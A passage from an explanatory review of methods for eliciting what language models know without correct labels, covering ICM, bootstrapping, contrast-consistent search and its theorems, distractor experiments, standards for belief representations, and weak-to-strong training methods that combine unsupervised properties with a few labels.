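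*Bootstrapping* closes most of the remaining gap. The model first labels some examples with a zero-shot prompt. It then labels a new batch, using eight of its first predictions, four "True" and four "False", as worked examples. The final prompt includes 128 predictions from that batch. In the best version, the researchers removed contradictions after each round. For instance, when several solutions to a maths problem conflicted, they marked the highest-scoring solution and any others with the same final answer as true, and the rest as false. Preferring the model's most confident predictions helped in the first round on TruthfulQA but made little difference after that.

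Consistency helps even without bootstrapping. Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with the contradictions removed almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, though not on TruthfulQA. The groups of related claims thus supply some of the information that labels normally provide. For example, if exactly one of two replies is better, the model only has to be more confident in the better reply than in the other, and its overall tendency to answer "True" or "False" no longer matters.

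These methods also need much less computation. To check one new label, ICM must predict every label already in the set, so labelling 1,000 examples takes at least 500,000 predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with ICM, using a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. For this reason, Canavan and colleagues chose bootstrapping over ICM for their tests.

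### Problems with the original results

On TruthfulQA, some of ICM's success may come from the correct labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes ICM's consistency rule as forbidding two different answers to one question from both being correct. But Shrivastava and colleagues report that the actual rule depends on the correct labels, because it requires two answers to a question to receive the same label if they are both right or both wrong, and opposite labels otherwise.

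The proposed answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule requires the same label for all of them. A model that recognizes only London as a capital will then label all four correctly. For a question with six proposed answers, the rule reduces the possible sets of labels from 64 to two. It can't fully explain ICM's result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed it, but a supervisor without correct labels could not apply it.

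Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. On author gender, it rose to about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Wen and colleagues had been suspicious of their original results and had checked them by repeating the runs with the correct labels deleted from the file. One of them also replicated the findings with a different model and separate code. The published code may therefore be faulty, or the search may be very sensitive to details.

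One such detail is a stray space at the end of the prompt. Llama models usually process a word together with the space before it, so when a prompt already ends in a space, they tend to predict a number instead. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels more, so some of ICM's apparent advantage over simple prompting may reflect a poor prompt. The gap on author gender also shrank in the new experiments. Zero-shot prompting scored about 75%, ten points higher than in the original work, and correct labels gave about 78%.

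The gap between training on the model's own labels and training on correct ones was clearer with larger datasets. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about ten percentage points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases they gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. As with majority voting, generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but bootstrapping and random examples still did not improve with the extra data. Shrivastava and colleagues think that large amounts of correct data teach the model something new, which methods that draw out existing knowledge cannot do. They did not test ICM at this size.

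### Whether coherence does the work

If random labels close between 53% and 93% of the gap, then much of ICM's gain over zero-shot prompting has little to do with selecting the right concept. The model needed examples of the task, and almost any would have worked. Coherence and consistency can account for at most the remaining 7% to 47%.

Coherence could still explain that remainder, because bootstrapping tends to make the whole set of labels more coherent without calculating a score. In each round, the model chooses labels that are probable given earlier ones. Gadetsky and colleagues used a very similar procedure and found that joint probability and accuracy rose together from round to round. Their version raised average accuracy on the 13 tasks from 60.1% to 79.3%, close to the 82.6% that prompts with correct labels achieved. The 2026 results are therefore evidence mainly against ICM's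 compute-heavy search. They don't show whether coherence makes the labels accurate or merely rises with accuracy as the model gets better examples. A direct test would compare sets of labels that are equally coherent but follow different concepts.

When Shrivastava and colleagues trained probes with a method based on mutual predictability, the probes performed about as well as CCS, and often close to probes trained on correct labels. The researchers explain that, for a linear probe, making labels predictable amounts to finding a direction that splits the examples into two well-separated groups, which the confidence loss in CCS also favours. This suggests that the large gap between ICM and CCS in the original results comes more from prompting and fine-tuning than from a better criterion for truth.

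All these datasets were also favourable, with roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, a definite answer for each claim, and no feature more prominent than the intended one. The only exception in the original work was the task about poems that mention the sun, where ICM failed. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such methods to draw out superhuman knowledge, because a widespread human error can be both prominent and perfectly coherent.

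### Moral judgements without agreed answers

Moral questions would be a natural use for ICM, because people disagree about them and careful labels are expensive. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. Fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and slightly better for three of the models.

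On ETHICS, a second benchmark, the gains depended on the kind of moral question. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense judgements and from about 58% to 80% on questions of duty and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions. Utilitarian questions ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant, for example a game of hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle or one that tires him out enough for a nap. Alizadeh and colleagues think that the models struggle to weigh consequences. Pretraining may also give a model no single ranking of such similar outcomes, and then ICM would have no salient concept to find.

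Accuracy means something different here than in mathematics. The Norm Bank paper describes the dataset as a record of its participants' views, not as a standard of right and wrong. The annotators of ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes cases on which they disagreed. A high score therefore shows that the model's most coherent labels match these people's opinions on fairly uncontroversial cases. A model that predicted their opinions could score as well as one that judged the cases for itself.

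The third test combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups and counted how often a model failed to affirm that a group had, or should have, a right. The error rate was 12.0% for pretrained models, 9.9% for their chat versions and 4.1% with ICM. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But "True" is scored as correct for every statement, so a model that ignored the statements and always answered "True" would make no errors. Mutual predictability is prone to this kind of collapse, in which everything gets the same label, so the low error rate could reflect either fairness or collapse. Some statements are also doubtful as descriptions of the present world, since many people lack rights they should have.

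Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM with a written list of principles. People would choose the principles, ICM would label which replies follow them better, and people would then check that the model had applied each principle as they intended. This leaves the moral choice to people, but the check may be difficult when a principle can be read in several ways, because ICM has to mark every claim true or false.

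Canavan and colleagues found that related methods do not signal such cases. They mixed maths solutions with political value statements and measured what share of the variation in the methods' scores came from the maths. Ideally the share would be close to 100%, with confident scores for the maths and intermediate ones for the political statements. At 50%, the scores would vary as much for the political statements as for the maths. None of the label-free methods, including bootstrapping, reached 60%, so their scores were about as confident for contested political values as for maths.

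## The case that these properties fit too many concepts

CCS, paraphrase tests and ICM each look for a property that true answers have, such as consistency or predictability. They work only if few other sets of answers share that property. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the CCS loss does not meet this condition, because any way of answering the questions can score exactly as well as the right answers. They also showed that in practice probes often learn something other than the right answers. The same year, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that consistency rules alone could never single out the truth.

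### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might depend on the question's length, its first letter or the toss of a coin. For each question *q*ᵢ, define a probe that gives these outputs for the "Yes" text and the "No" text:

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The first theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss, which is zero, and that its answers are exactly those of *h*. To prove it, substitute the outputs into the two loss terms:

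$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

The consistency loss is zero because the two outputs always add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero because *h* is either 0 or 1, so one of the outputs is 0. The probe's answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, and both equal *h*.

In the table, *h* is 1 if the question begins with "Is" and 0 otherwise.

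| Question | *h* | Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Total loss | Probe's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is grass blue? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is Paris in France? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The probe has zero loss but gets only one answer right. A hundred questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, and for each set there is a probe that gives those answers with zero loss.

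Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so their loss is never quite zero. The second theorem covers them, using the corrected confidence loss. Take any probe *p*, whose answers are *f*ₚ, and any other set of answers *g*. Where the two sets agree, leave the probe's outputs alone. Where they differ, replace each output with 1 minus that output. In symbols, the new probe is

$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right], \qquad \text{where } a \oplus b = (1-a)b + (1-b)a$$

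The bracket is 1 where the answers differ and 0 where they agree. By the theorem, *p*′ has exactly the same loss as *p* and gives the answers *g*. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which switches the answer from "Yes" to "No". The first pair adds up to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.01 for both. The corrected confidence loss depends on the smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and it stays the same because the change only rearranges these four numbers.

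A low loss alone is therefore not evidence of accuracy, because for any probe that is right on every question, there is another with the same loss that is wrong on every question.

### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove only that such probes exist, not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them.

Restricting probes to linear ones rules out very little on a small dataset. A linear probe has one weight for each activation, often thousands. If it has at least twice as many weights as there are questions, it can usually fit almost any rule on those questions. But a probe fitted to a rule unrelated to the activations would fail on new questions. Features that the model itself represents are more serious alternatives to truth, because a probe for one of them would also work on new questions.

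Which of these features a probe learns depends on its *inductive bias*, a training method's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this bias could depend on the prompt, the training algorithm or the choice of model, and that nobody has a good argument that any of these favours the truth. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss in CCS pushes the probe towards whatever is most prominent in the activations, which may not be the truth.

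### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding prominent features of their own. They mainly used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, along with two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS, run from 50 random starting points, with the principal component method and k-means, a standard algorithm that here sorts the examples into two groups.

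They first added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the film reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, this reduced all three methods to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The principal component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. A probe trained on correct labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations did contain the right answers. On a task about the topics of short texts, however, the principal component and k-means still found the right answers, and the instruction-trained T5 was more resistant to the added words.

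It may seem odd that CCS can find "Banana" at all, since the word is in both texts of a pair and the probe has to give them opposite outputs. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by combinations of features. Suppose that the model has a direction that responds to the label and the extra word together:

| Extra word | Position of the text labelled "positive" | Position of the text labelled "negative" |
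|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

Each column already averages to zero, so the normalization step in CCS changes nothing. A probe along this direction gives confident, opposite outputs on every pair, and its answer depends only on the extra word. It is an example of the probe in the first theorem, with "Banana" as the rule *h*.

The next experiment replaced "Banana" with an opinion, which real datasets are more likely to contain. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This took one statement of her opinion with Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, and several with the instruction-trained T5. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only detect whether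 the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the text, rather than represent Alice's beliefs.

That shortcut was not available in the third experiment, because Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The task was to choose a text's topic, and the prompt's worked examples showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting points. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate. However, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three other models, where CCS was highly accurate. They also found that Alice's explicit opinions affected probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

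The fourth experiment compared three prompts for asking about the answers in TruthfulQA, without adding a distractor. One was a plain question, one added instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths, and one attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received those instructions. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods were more accurate with either of the longer prompts. Laurito and colleagues found the same with Mistral-7B on a similar dataset. The principal component was 66% accurate with the plain prompt and 79% accurate with each of the others, whereas a probe trained on correct labels scored 81% with all three. The activations therefore contained information about which answers were correct under every prompt, but the prompt affected how prominent that information was, and a supervisor without correct labels would not know which prompt to trust.

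Farquhar and colleagues recommend two sanity checks for any new method of this kind:

1. Run the method on modified prompts, for example with random words or a character's opinion added, and see whether its accuracy falls.
2. Score its answers against the added feature as well as against the right answers.

The second check is especially useful to a supervisor because whoever added "Banana" knows where it is and can compare the answers with it without needing correct labels. But the check can reveal only failures that someone thought to test for. Accuracy can also hide a problem. In the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, the principal component stayed accurate, but a plot of the activations showed that company texts were also separated from the rest. A different prompt might have made that the most prominent difference.

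These results include probes from every starting point, whereas Burns, Ye and colleagues kept only the probe with the lowest loss out of ten. Choosing by loss might have removed some of the bad probes, but the theorems give no reason to expect this, since a bad probe can have as low a loss as a good one.

### Coherent answers that are not about truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, added no distractors and still found probes that had low loss but did not track truth. They trained CCS on simple facts paired with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", using a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The average loss was between 0.003 and 0.013, depending on the layer. For comparison, outputs of 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation give a loss of 0.05. The probes' accuracy was only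 50% to 57%, in effect no better than guessing.

In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. Their outputs averaged 0.97 or more on sentences without a negation and 0.04 or less on negated sentences. These probes were small neural networks, which could still detect the negation after normalization. The 2024 journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, adds that linear probes could not do this, but that they found other directions with low loss and no correlation with truth. So training does find some of the useless probes that the theorems describe.

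Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no amount of coherence can identify truth. A probe might detect whether a statement is true and most people believe it, or simply whether most people believe it. Write *B*(*x*) for "most people believe *x*". By the laws of probability,

$$\Pr(x \wedge B(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg B(x)) = 1$$

They conclude that "true and widely believed" is as coherent as "true". The equation is correct, but CCS uses a different sum, the probe's output for a statement plus its output for the statement's negation. Suppose a statement is true but few people believe it. Then neither the statement nor its negation is both true and widely believed, so a probe for this property outputs 0 for both and has a consistency loss of 1. CCS would therefore penalize this probe on exactly the questions where truth and popular belief differ.

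The argument works better for "most people believe it". When most people reject a statement, they generally accept its negation, so a probe for popular belief passes the test. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a later paper by the same philosophers, mentions the strongest example, which is truth in some other possible world. A detective in a novel, for instance, may live at an address that doesn't exist in our world. Statements about the novel's world obey every law of logic, so no logical test could distinguish "true in the novel" from "true".

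### Four standards for a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether language models have beliefs. They worry that a probe's output, even when accurate, might not be what the model believes. They compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice and are very accurate, but they are not what the uncle believes, and he doesn't act on them.

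*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* therefore proposes four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. The last column covers whether a researcher could test them without correct labels.

| Standard | Requirement | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about things the model should know | Needed, but only for settled questions |
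| Coherence | It obeys logic, gives rewordings the same verdict and extends to compound statements | Not needed |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | Needed to show that it tracks truth in each subject, but not to compare directions found without labels |
| Use | The model relies on it, as on a belief, to produce its output | Needed to show that performance suffers, but not to show that the output changes |

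Accuracy, the standard most clearly tied to labels, fails to rule out some of the same rival concepts as coherence. Researchers can label only clear, settled statements, which are nearly always "true", "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online" all at once. In one of Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, probes trained on labels scored 83% on scientific facts but 41% on negated facts, which they had not trained on. Bao and colleagues later found such failures mainly in weaker models, but better models would not remove the overlap between truth and accepted opinion.

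To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and watch the output. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should choose the newspaper. The theorems do not cover this test, because they concern only a probe's outputs and not what the model does with the feature. The rule in the table above would fail the test, because altering the model's record of whether a question begins with "Is" should not change its answers about cats. But a model answering on Alice's behalf uses its representation of her opinions, so that representation could pass. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also warns that nobody knows in enough detail how a model turns beliefs into text, which makes it hard to say what effect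 a belief should have.

In a more recent test, Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single degree of belief was inferred from a model's outputs alone and used to predict its responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions were accurate enough that Smolin and Wilder consider "belief" a useful description, and predictability generally rose with capability. This makes it more plausible that there is a belief for a probe to find, but a supervisor still can't tell from this result which of many coherent directions represents that belief, or whether the belief is true.

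### Would more rules narrow the field?

The theorems apply only to the CCS loss, which checks each question separately. A method that also checked consistency across statements joined by "and", "or" and "if" would rule out most arbitrary features. For example, ten unrelated statements can be joined in pairs with "and" to make 45 compound statements. There are about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ ways to mark all 55 statements true or false, but only 1,024 are logically consistent, because the marks on the ten basic statements determine the rest.

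But those 1,024 include every possible way of marking the ten basic statements. Adding more compounds of these statements would not reduce the number, since each of the 1,024 describes a possible world. The first theorem therefore still holds for the basic statements, however many purely logical rules are added. Only facts that connect the statements, such as that a city in France is also in Europe, could reduce the number further, and the supervisor would already have to know them.

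Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to avoid crude distractors such as "Banana". They doubt these methods would avoid a representation of someone else's beliefs, because people's beliefs are fairly consistent too.

### Removing distractors by clustering

Laurito and colleagues instead try to remove distractors before the search. Their method, *cluster normalization*, averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, sorts the averages into clusters, and normalizes each cluster separately. In the "Banana" example, the reviews with "Banana" form one cluster and those with "Shed" another. Within the "Banana" cluster, every text labelled "positive" is at +1 on the combined direction. Subtracting the cluster's average moves them all to 0, which removes the distracting feature.

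This step should preserve the difference between true and false texts. Every pair contains one of each, so the difference largely cancels in the pair's average and should not affect the clusters. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Mistral-7B.

| Experiment | CCS | CCS with clusters | Principal component | Principal component with clusters | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
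| Alice's explicit opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Plain prompt, no distractor | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |

The method recovers much of the lost accuracy in the first two experiments, except for the principal component with Alice's opinion. It does not appear to remove the sensitivity to wording (last row). Canavan and colleagues tried it on some of their 2026 stress tests and found that it did not change their conclusions.

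Both theorems still apply after cluster normalization, since they hold for any activations. Normalization changes the inductive bias by making some rivals less prominent. It works on features that both texts in a pair share, such as an extra word. Most people accept one text in a pair and reject the other, so popular belief differs within the pair and cancels in the average, just as truth does. The clusters therefore can't separate popular belief from truth. Laurito and colleagues likewise state that their method cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

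### What mutual predictability adds

The first theorem does not apply to ICM. If someone labels 100 claims by tossing a coin, the model can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, so the mutual predictability is 100 × ln 0.5 ≈ −69. The true labels score about −11 if the model can predict each one with probability 0.9. Wen and colleagues' criterion therefore rejects nearly all of the 10³⁰ sets of answers that CCS scores equally.

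However, it does not reject the rivals that caused trouble in the experiments. If every claim ended in "Banana" or "Shed" and the labels followed those words, a capable model would soon learn the pattern. If it then predicted each label with probability 0.99, the score would be about −1, well above the score for the true labels. Labels that followed Alice's stated opinions could score equally well. ICM's logical rules would exclude labels based on the random words if those labels broke the rules, but would not exclude labels based on Alice's opinions if her opinions were consistent.

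The search can also miss labels that score highly. In the experiment with poems, labels based on the word "sun" were probably very predictable, since a model can easily learn that pattern from examples. The search did not find them, perhaps because it started from the model's own idea of a good poem. As with CCS, the result seems to depend on inductive bias as well as on the score.

### If only a few rivals remain

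In another reply, Burns suggested in 2022 that only a few features in a model may behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and then work out which one represents what the model knows. Schouten and Bloem's version of CCS could help find them. It scores each direction by how consistently it separates the pairs, and on datasets where CCS was unreliable, the scores showed that the pairs did not isolate a single feature. A result like this would at least warn a supervisor that there are rival features.

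Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few rival concepts. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs associated with many political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Ten correct labels could still single out one candidate among a thousand if each label eliminated half of those that remained. But a supervisor can supply correct labels only for questions that people can answer. Experts know the right answers to questions about common misconceptions, so labels for those questions would eliminate a representation of popular belief, but not a representation of what experts believe.

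## The case for combining unsupervised properties with some labels

At best, CCS narrows the search for truth to two candidates, a probe and the same probe with its outputs reversed. A few labels, even fairly inaccurate ones, are enough to choose between them. In the example of the hundred marked answers, a probe that is always right agrees with 70 of the marks and its reverse agrees with 30. The marks are therefore good enough to choose between these two probes, although a supervisor simulator would fit them even better.

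The middle position in the debate is to use an unsupervised property to reduce the candidates to a few, then choose among them with outside information, usually labels. A simulation in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how little information the labels may need to add. A statistical model sorts items into two classes using only a language model's repeated judgements. If the language model accepts items outside the class more often than items in it, the statistical model's ranking of the items is backwards, with an AUROC of 0.27. Correct labels for 10% of the items raise this to 0.72. Reversing the original ranking would have given 0.73, so the labels added little beyond the correct direction.

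Wen and colleagues' AI agents used weak labels in a similar way for weak-to-strong training. They fitted a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe to the strong model and chose whichever of its two possible interpretations agreed with most of the weak labels. They then trained the model mainly on examples where the probe and the supervisor agreed, and rewarded confident answers that reversed when the two chat replies were swapped. The method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.93 on the chat-preference task, though the agents had test scores to guide them.

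### Letting the student overrule a label

The method that worked best for Burns and colleagues on language tasks, the *auxiliary confidence loss*, combines both kinds of information in every training step. For a yes-or-no question *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the student's probability of "yes" and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) the supervisor's. Let $\hat f_t(x)$ be the student's own answer as a definite label, which is 1 if *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The loss is

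$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which extends the −ln *p* loss to labels that are probabilities. The first term trains the student to match the supervisor's label, and the second makes it more confident in its current answer. Minimizing both terms together is equivalent to training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f_t$.

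Suppose the right answer is "yes". The student gives it a probability of 0.90, and the supervisor gives it 0.20. Let α be 0.75 and the threshold 0.5. Training moves the student's log-odds, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), in proportion to the difference between the label and the prediction. In the table, the step size is 1 and the student trains on this question alone.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the confidence loss |
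|---|---|---|
| Label the student trains on | 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80 |
| Change in log-odds | 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70 | 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 |
| Student's probability after one step | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Student's probability after many steps | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the student eventually learns the supervisor's mistake, whereas with the confidence loss its confidence drops slightly but it keeps the right answer. The same arithmetic also preserves the student's own mistakes. If the student assigns the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the supervisor assigns it 0.80, the blended label is 0.20 and the student stays wrong.

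Two details increase the supervisor's influence. The weight α starts at zero, so the student at first learns only from the labels, and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The threshold adjusts so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits balanced data. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of "yes" answers from the weak labels.

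The loss raised the median PGR, from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap in size between supervisor and student was widest. It also made students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of settings, their answers matched the correct ones more often than they matched the supervisor's. But when every question included the supervisor's answer, the average PGR was only 4.6%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The loss strengthens whatever the student already predicts, even if that prediction is a copy of the supervisor's answer.

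Burns and colleagues also tried adding the other two unsupervised properties to weak labels. For naturalness, they limited how far fine-tuning could change the model. For consistency, they had the student rephrase each question and penalized it for answering the two versions differently. Neither method helped, though they did not tune them carefully and tried the consistency method on only some of the datasets. They suspected that limiting the changes would matter more for students that were better at imitating their supervisors.

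### Knowing when to trust the student

Later experiments confirm that the confidence loss can make performance worse. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) compared the loss with their own method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a 14-billion-parameter student and two supervisors. The table gives PGR in per cent on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA).

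| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 | Selective method | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Selective method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

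On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor when the supervisor was GPT-2, but nearly doubled the PGR when the supervisor was better. The student was the same in both cases, so the loss's effect depended on what it had learned from the supervisor's labels.

The selective method uses correct labels from a different task to decide when the strong model should train on its own answers instead of the weak labels. The strong model answers school science questions from the ARC dataset, and a classifier learns to predict which of its answers are right. On the new task, the strong model trains on its own answer when the classifier gives that answer at least an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

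Some of the improvement may come from the extra correct labels. When Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the student but did not use it to select labels, between a third and three-quarters of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning remained. The classifier also works less well on questions unlike those it was trained on. Its AUROC was 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on GSM8K, no better than guessing. A supervisor who has correct labels only for easy questions would have the same problem on hard ones.

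The agents' methods had a similar limit. One relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, and it worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker. Another estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong and then relied on the strong model's own preferences. It reached a PGR of 0.78 with small models but gained only half a point at production scale. Wen and colleagues found that the larger model's stated preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and they suspect they had asked the model for its preferences badly.

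*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that, for models that link images with text, a newer method beat the best earlier method in five of six domains. The earlier methods included two confidence losses.

### Finding several concepts before choosing one

A student trained with the confidence loss settles on one concept during training, and the supervisor never sees the alternatives. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed finding the alternatives first. In the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, a network with two output layers, called *heads*, learns to label the photographs correctly with both heads. Training also pushes the heads to disagree on unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand. One head may then learn to recognize the animal and the other the background. A single correct label for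 a cow on sand shows which head to keep.

Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that reversed every answer of the first would still be using the same feature. Lee and colleagues instead minimize the *mutual information* between the heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's:

$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

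Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled examples on which the first head predicts *a* and the second predicts *b*. If each head predicts "cow" for half the photographs, the mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 whether their predictions always match or always differ. It is zero when their predictions are independent, in which case they differ on half the photographs.

The main test used pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the labelled pictures, bird and background always matched. An ordinary classifier was only 7% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, such as water birds on land. Training two heads to differ and using 16 labels to choose between them gave 82% accuracy on the worst combination. Using the same labels to choose between two networks that weren't trained to differ gave only 36%, presumably because neither had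 learned to recognize the bird.

The outside information can also be a person's knowledge of the task. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. A map of the regions that influenced each head showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew which part mattered could choose between them without labelling any new pictures.

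Gains were smaller on medical data. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a drain that doctors have already inserted, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. The two-headed method raised AUROC on patients without a drain only from 0.717 to 0.737. The method's first stage can also miss the intended concept, in which case labels can't select it. When four features in a picture all predicted the label, the best of four heads was 99% accurate on the easiest feature but only 53% on the hardest, where 69% was achievable.

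### How many labels the choice takes

Suppose the first stage produces 16 candidates, one of which is always right, and each of the other 15 differs from it on half the questions. A wrong candidate has a ½ chance of matching the correct label on a random question, and a 1 in 512 chance of matching nine in a row. The chance that any of the 15 survives nine labels is at most

$$15\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^9=\frac{15}{512}\approx 2.9\%$$

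Eight labels would leave a 5.9% risk, so nine are enough to bring it below 5%. More generally, if there are *N* candidates and each wrong one differs from the right one on a share *d* of the questions, the number of labels *m* must satisfy (*N* − 1)(1 − *d*)<sup>*m*</sup> < 0.05.

| Share of questions on which wrong candidates differ from the right one | Labels needed, 16 candidates | Labels needed, 1,000 candidates |
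|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 15 |
| 10% | 55 | 94 |
| 1% | 568 | 986 |
| 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The number of labels needed depends much more on how much the candidates disagree than on how many candidates there are. Choosing carefully which examples to label reduces that number further. In the test with digits and vehicles, Lee and colleagues found the better head with one label when they chose a picture on which the heads disagreed most. Using 32 labels on randomly chosen pictures worked about as well.

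Real candidates are seldom perfect, so the supervisor has to compare their accuracy instead of eliminating every one that makes a mistake. Lee and colleagues prove that the following number of random labels is enough to find the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in accuracy between the best head and the second best:

$$m=\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

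For 16 heads, a 5% risk and a difference of ten percentage points, this comes to 1,293 labels. That is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer labels are often enough, but telling apart two nearly equal candidates always takes many.

### Questions that people get wrong

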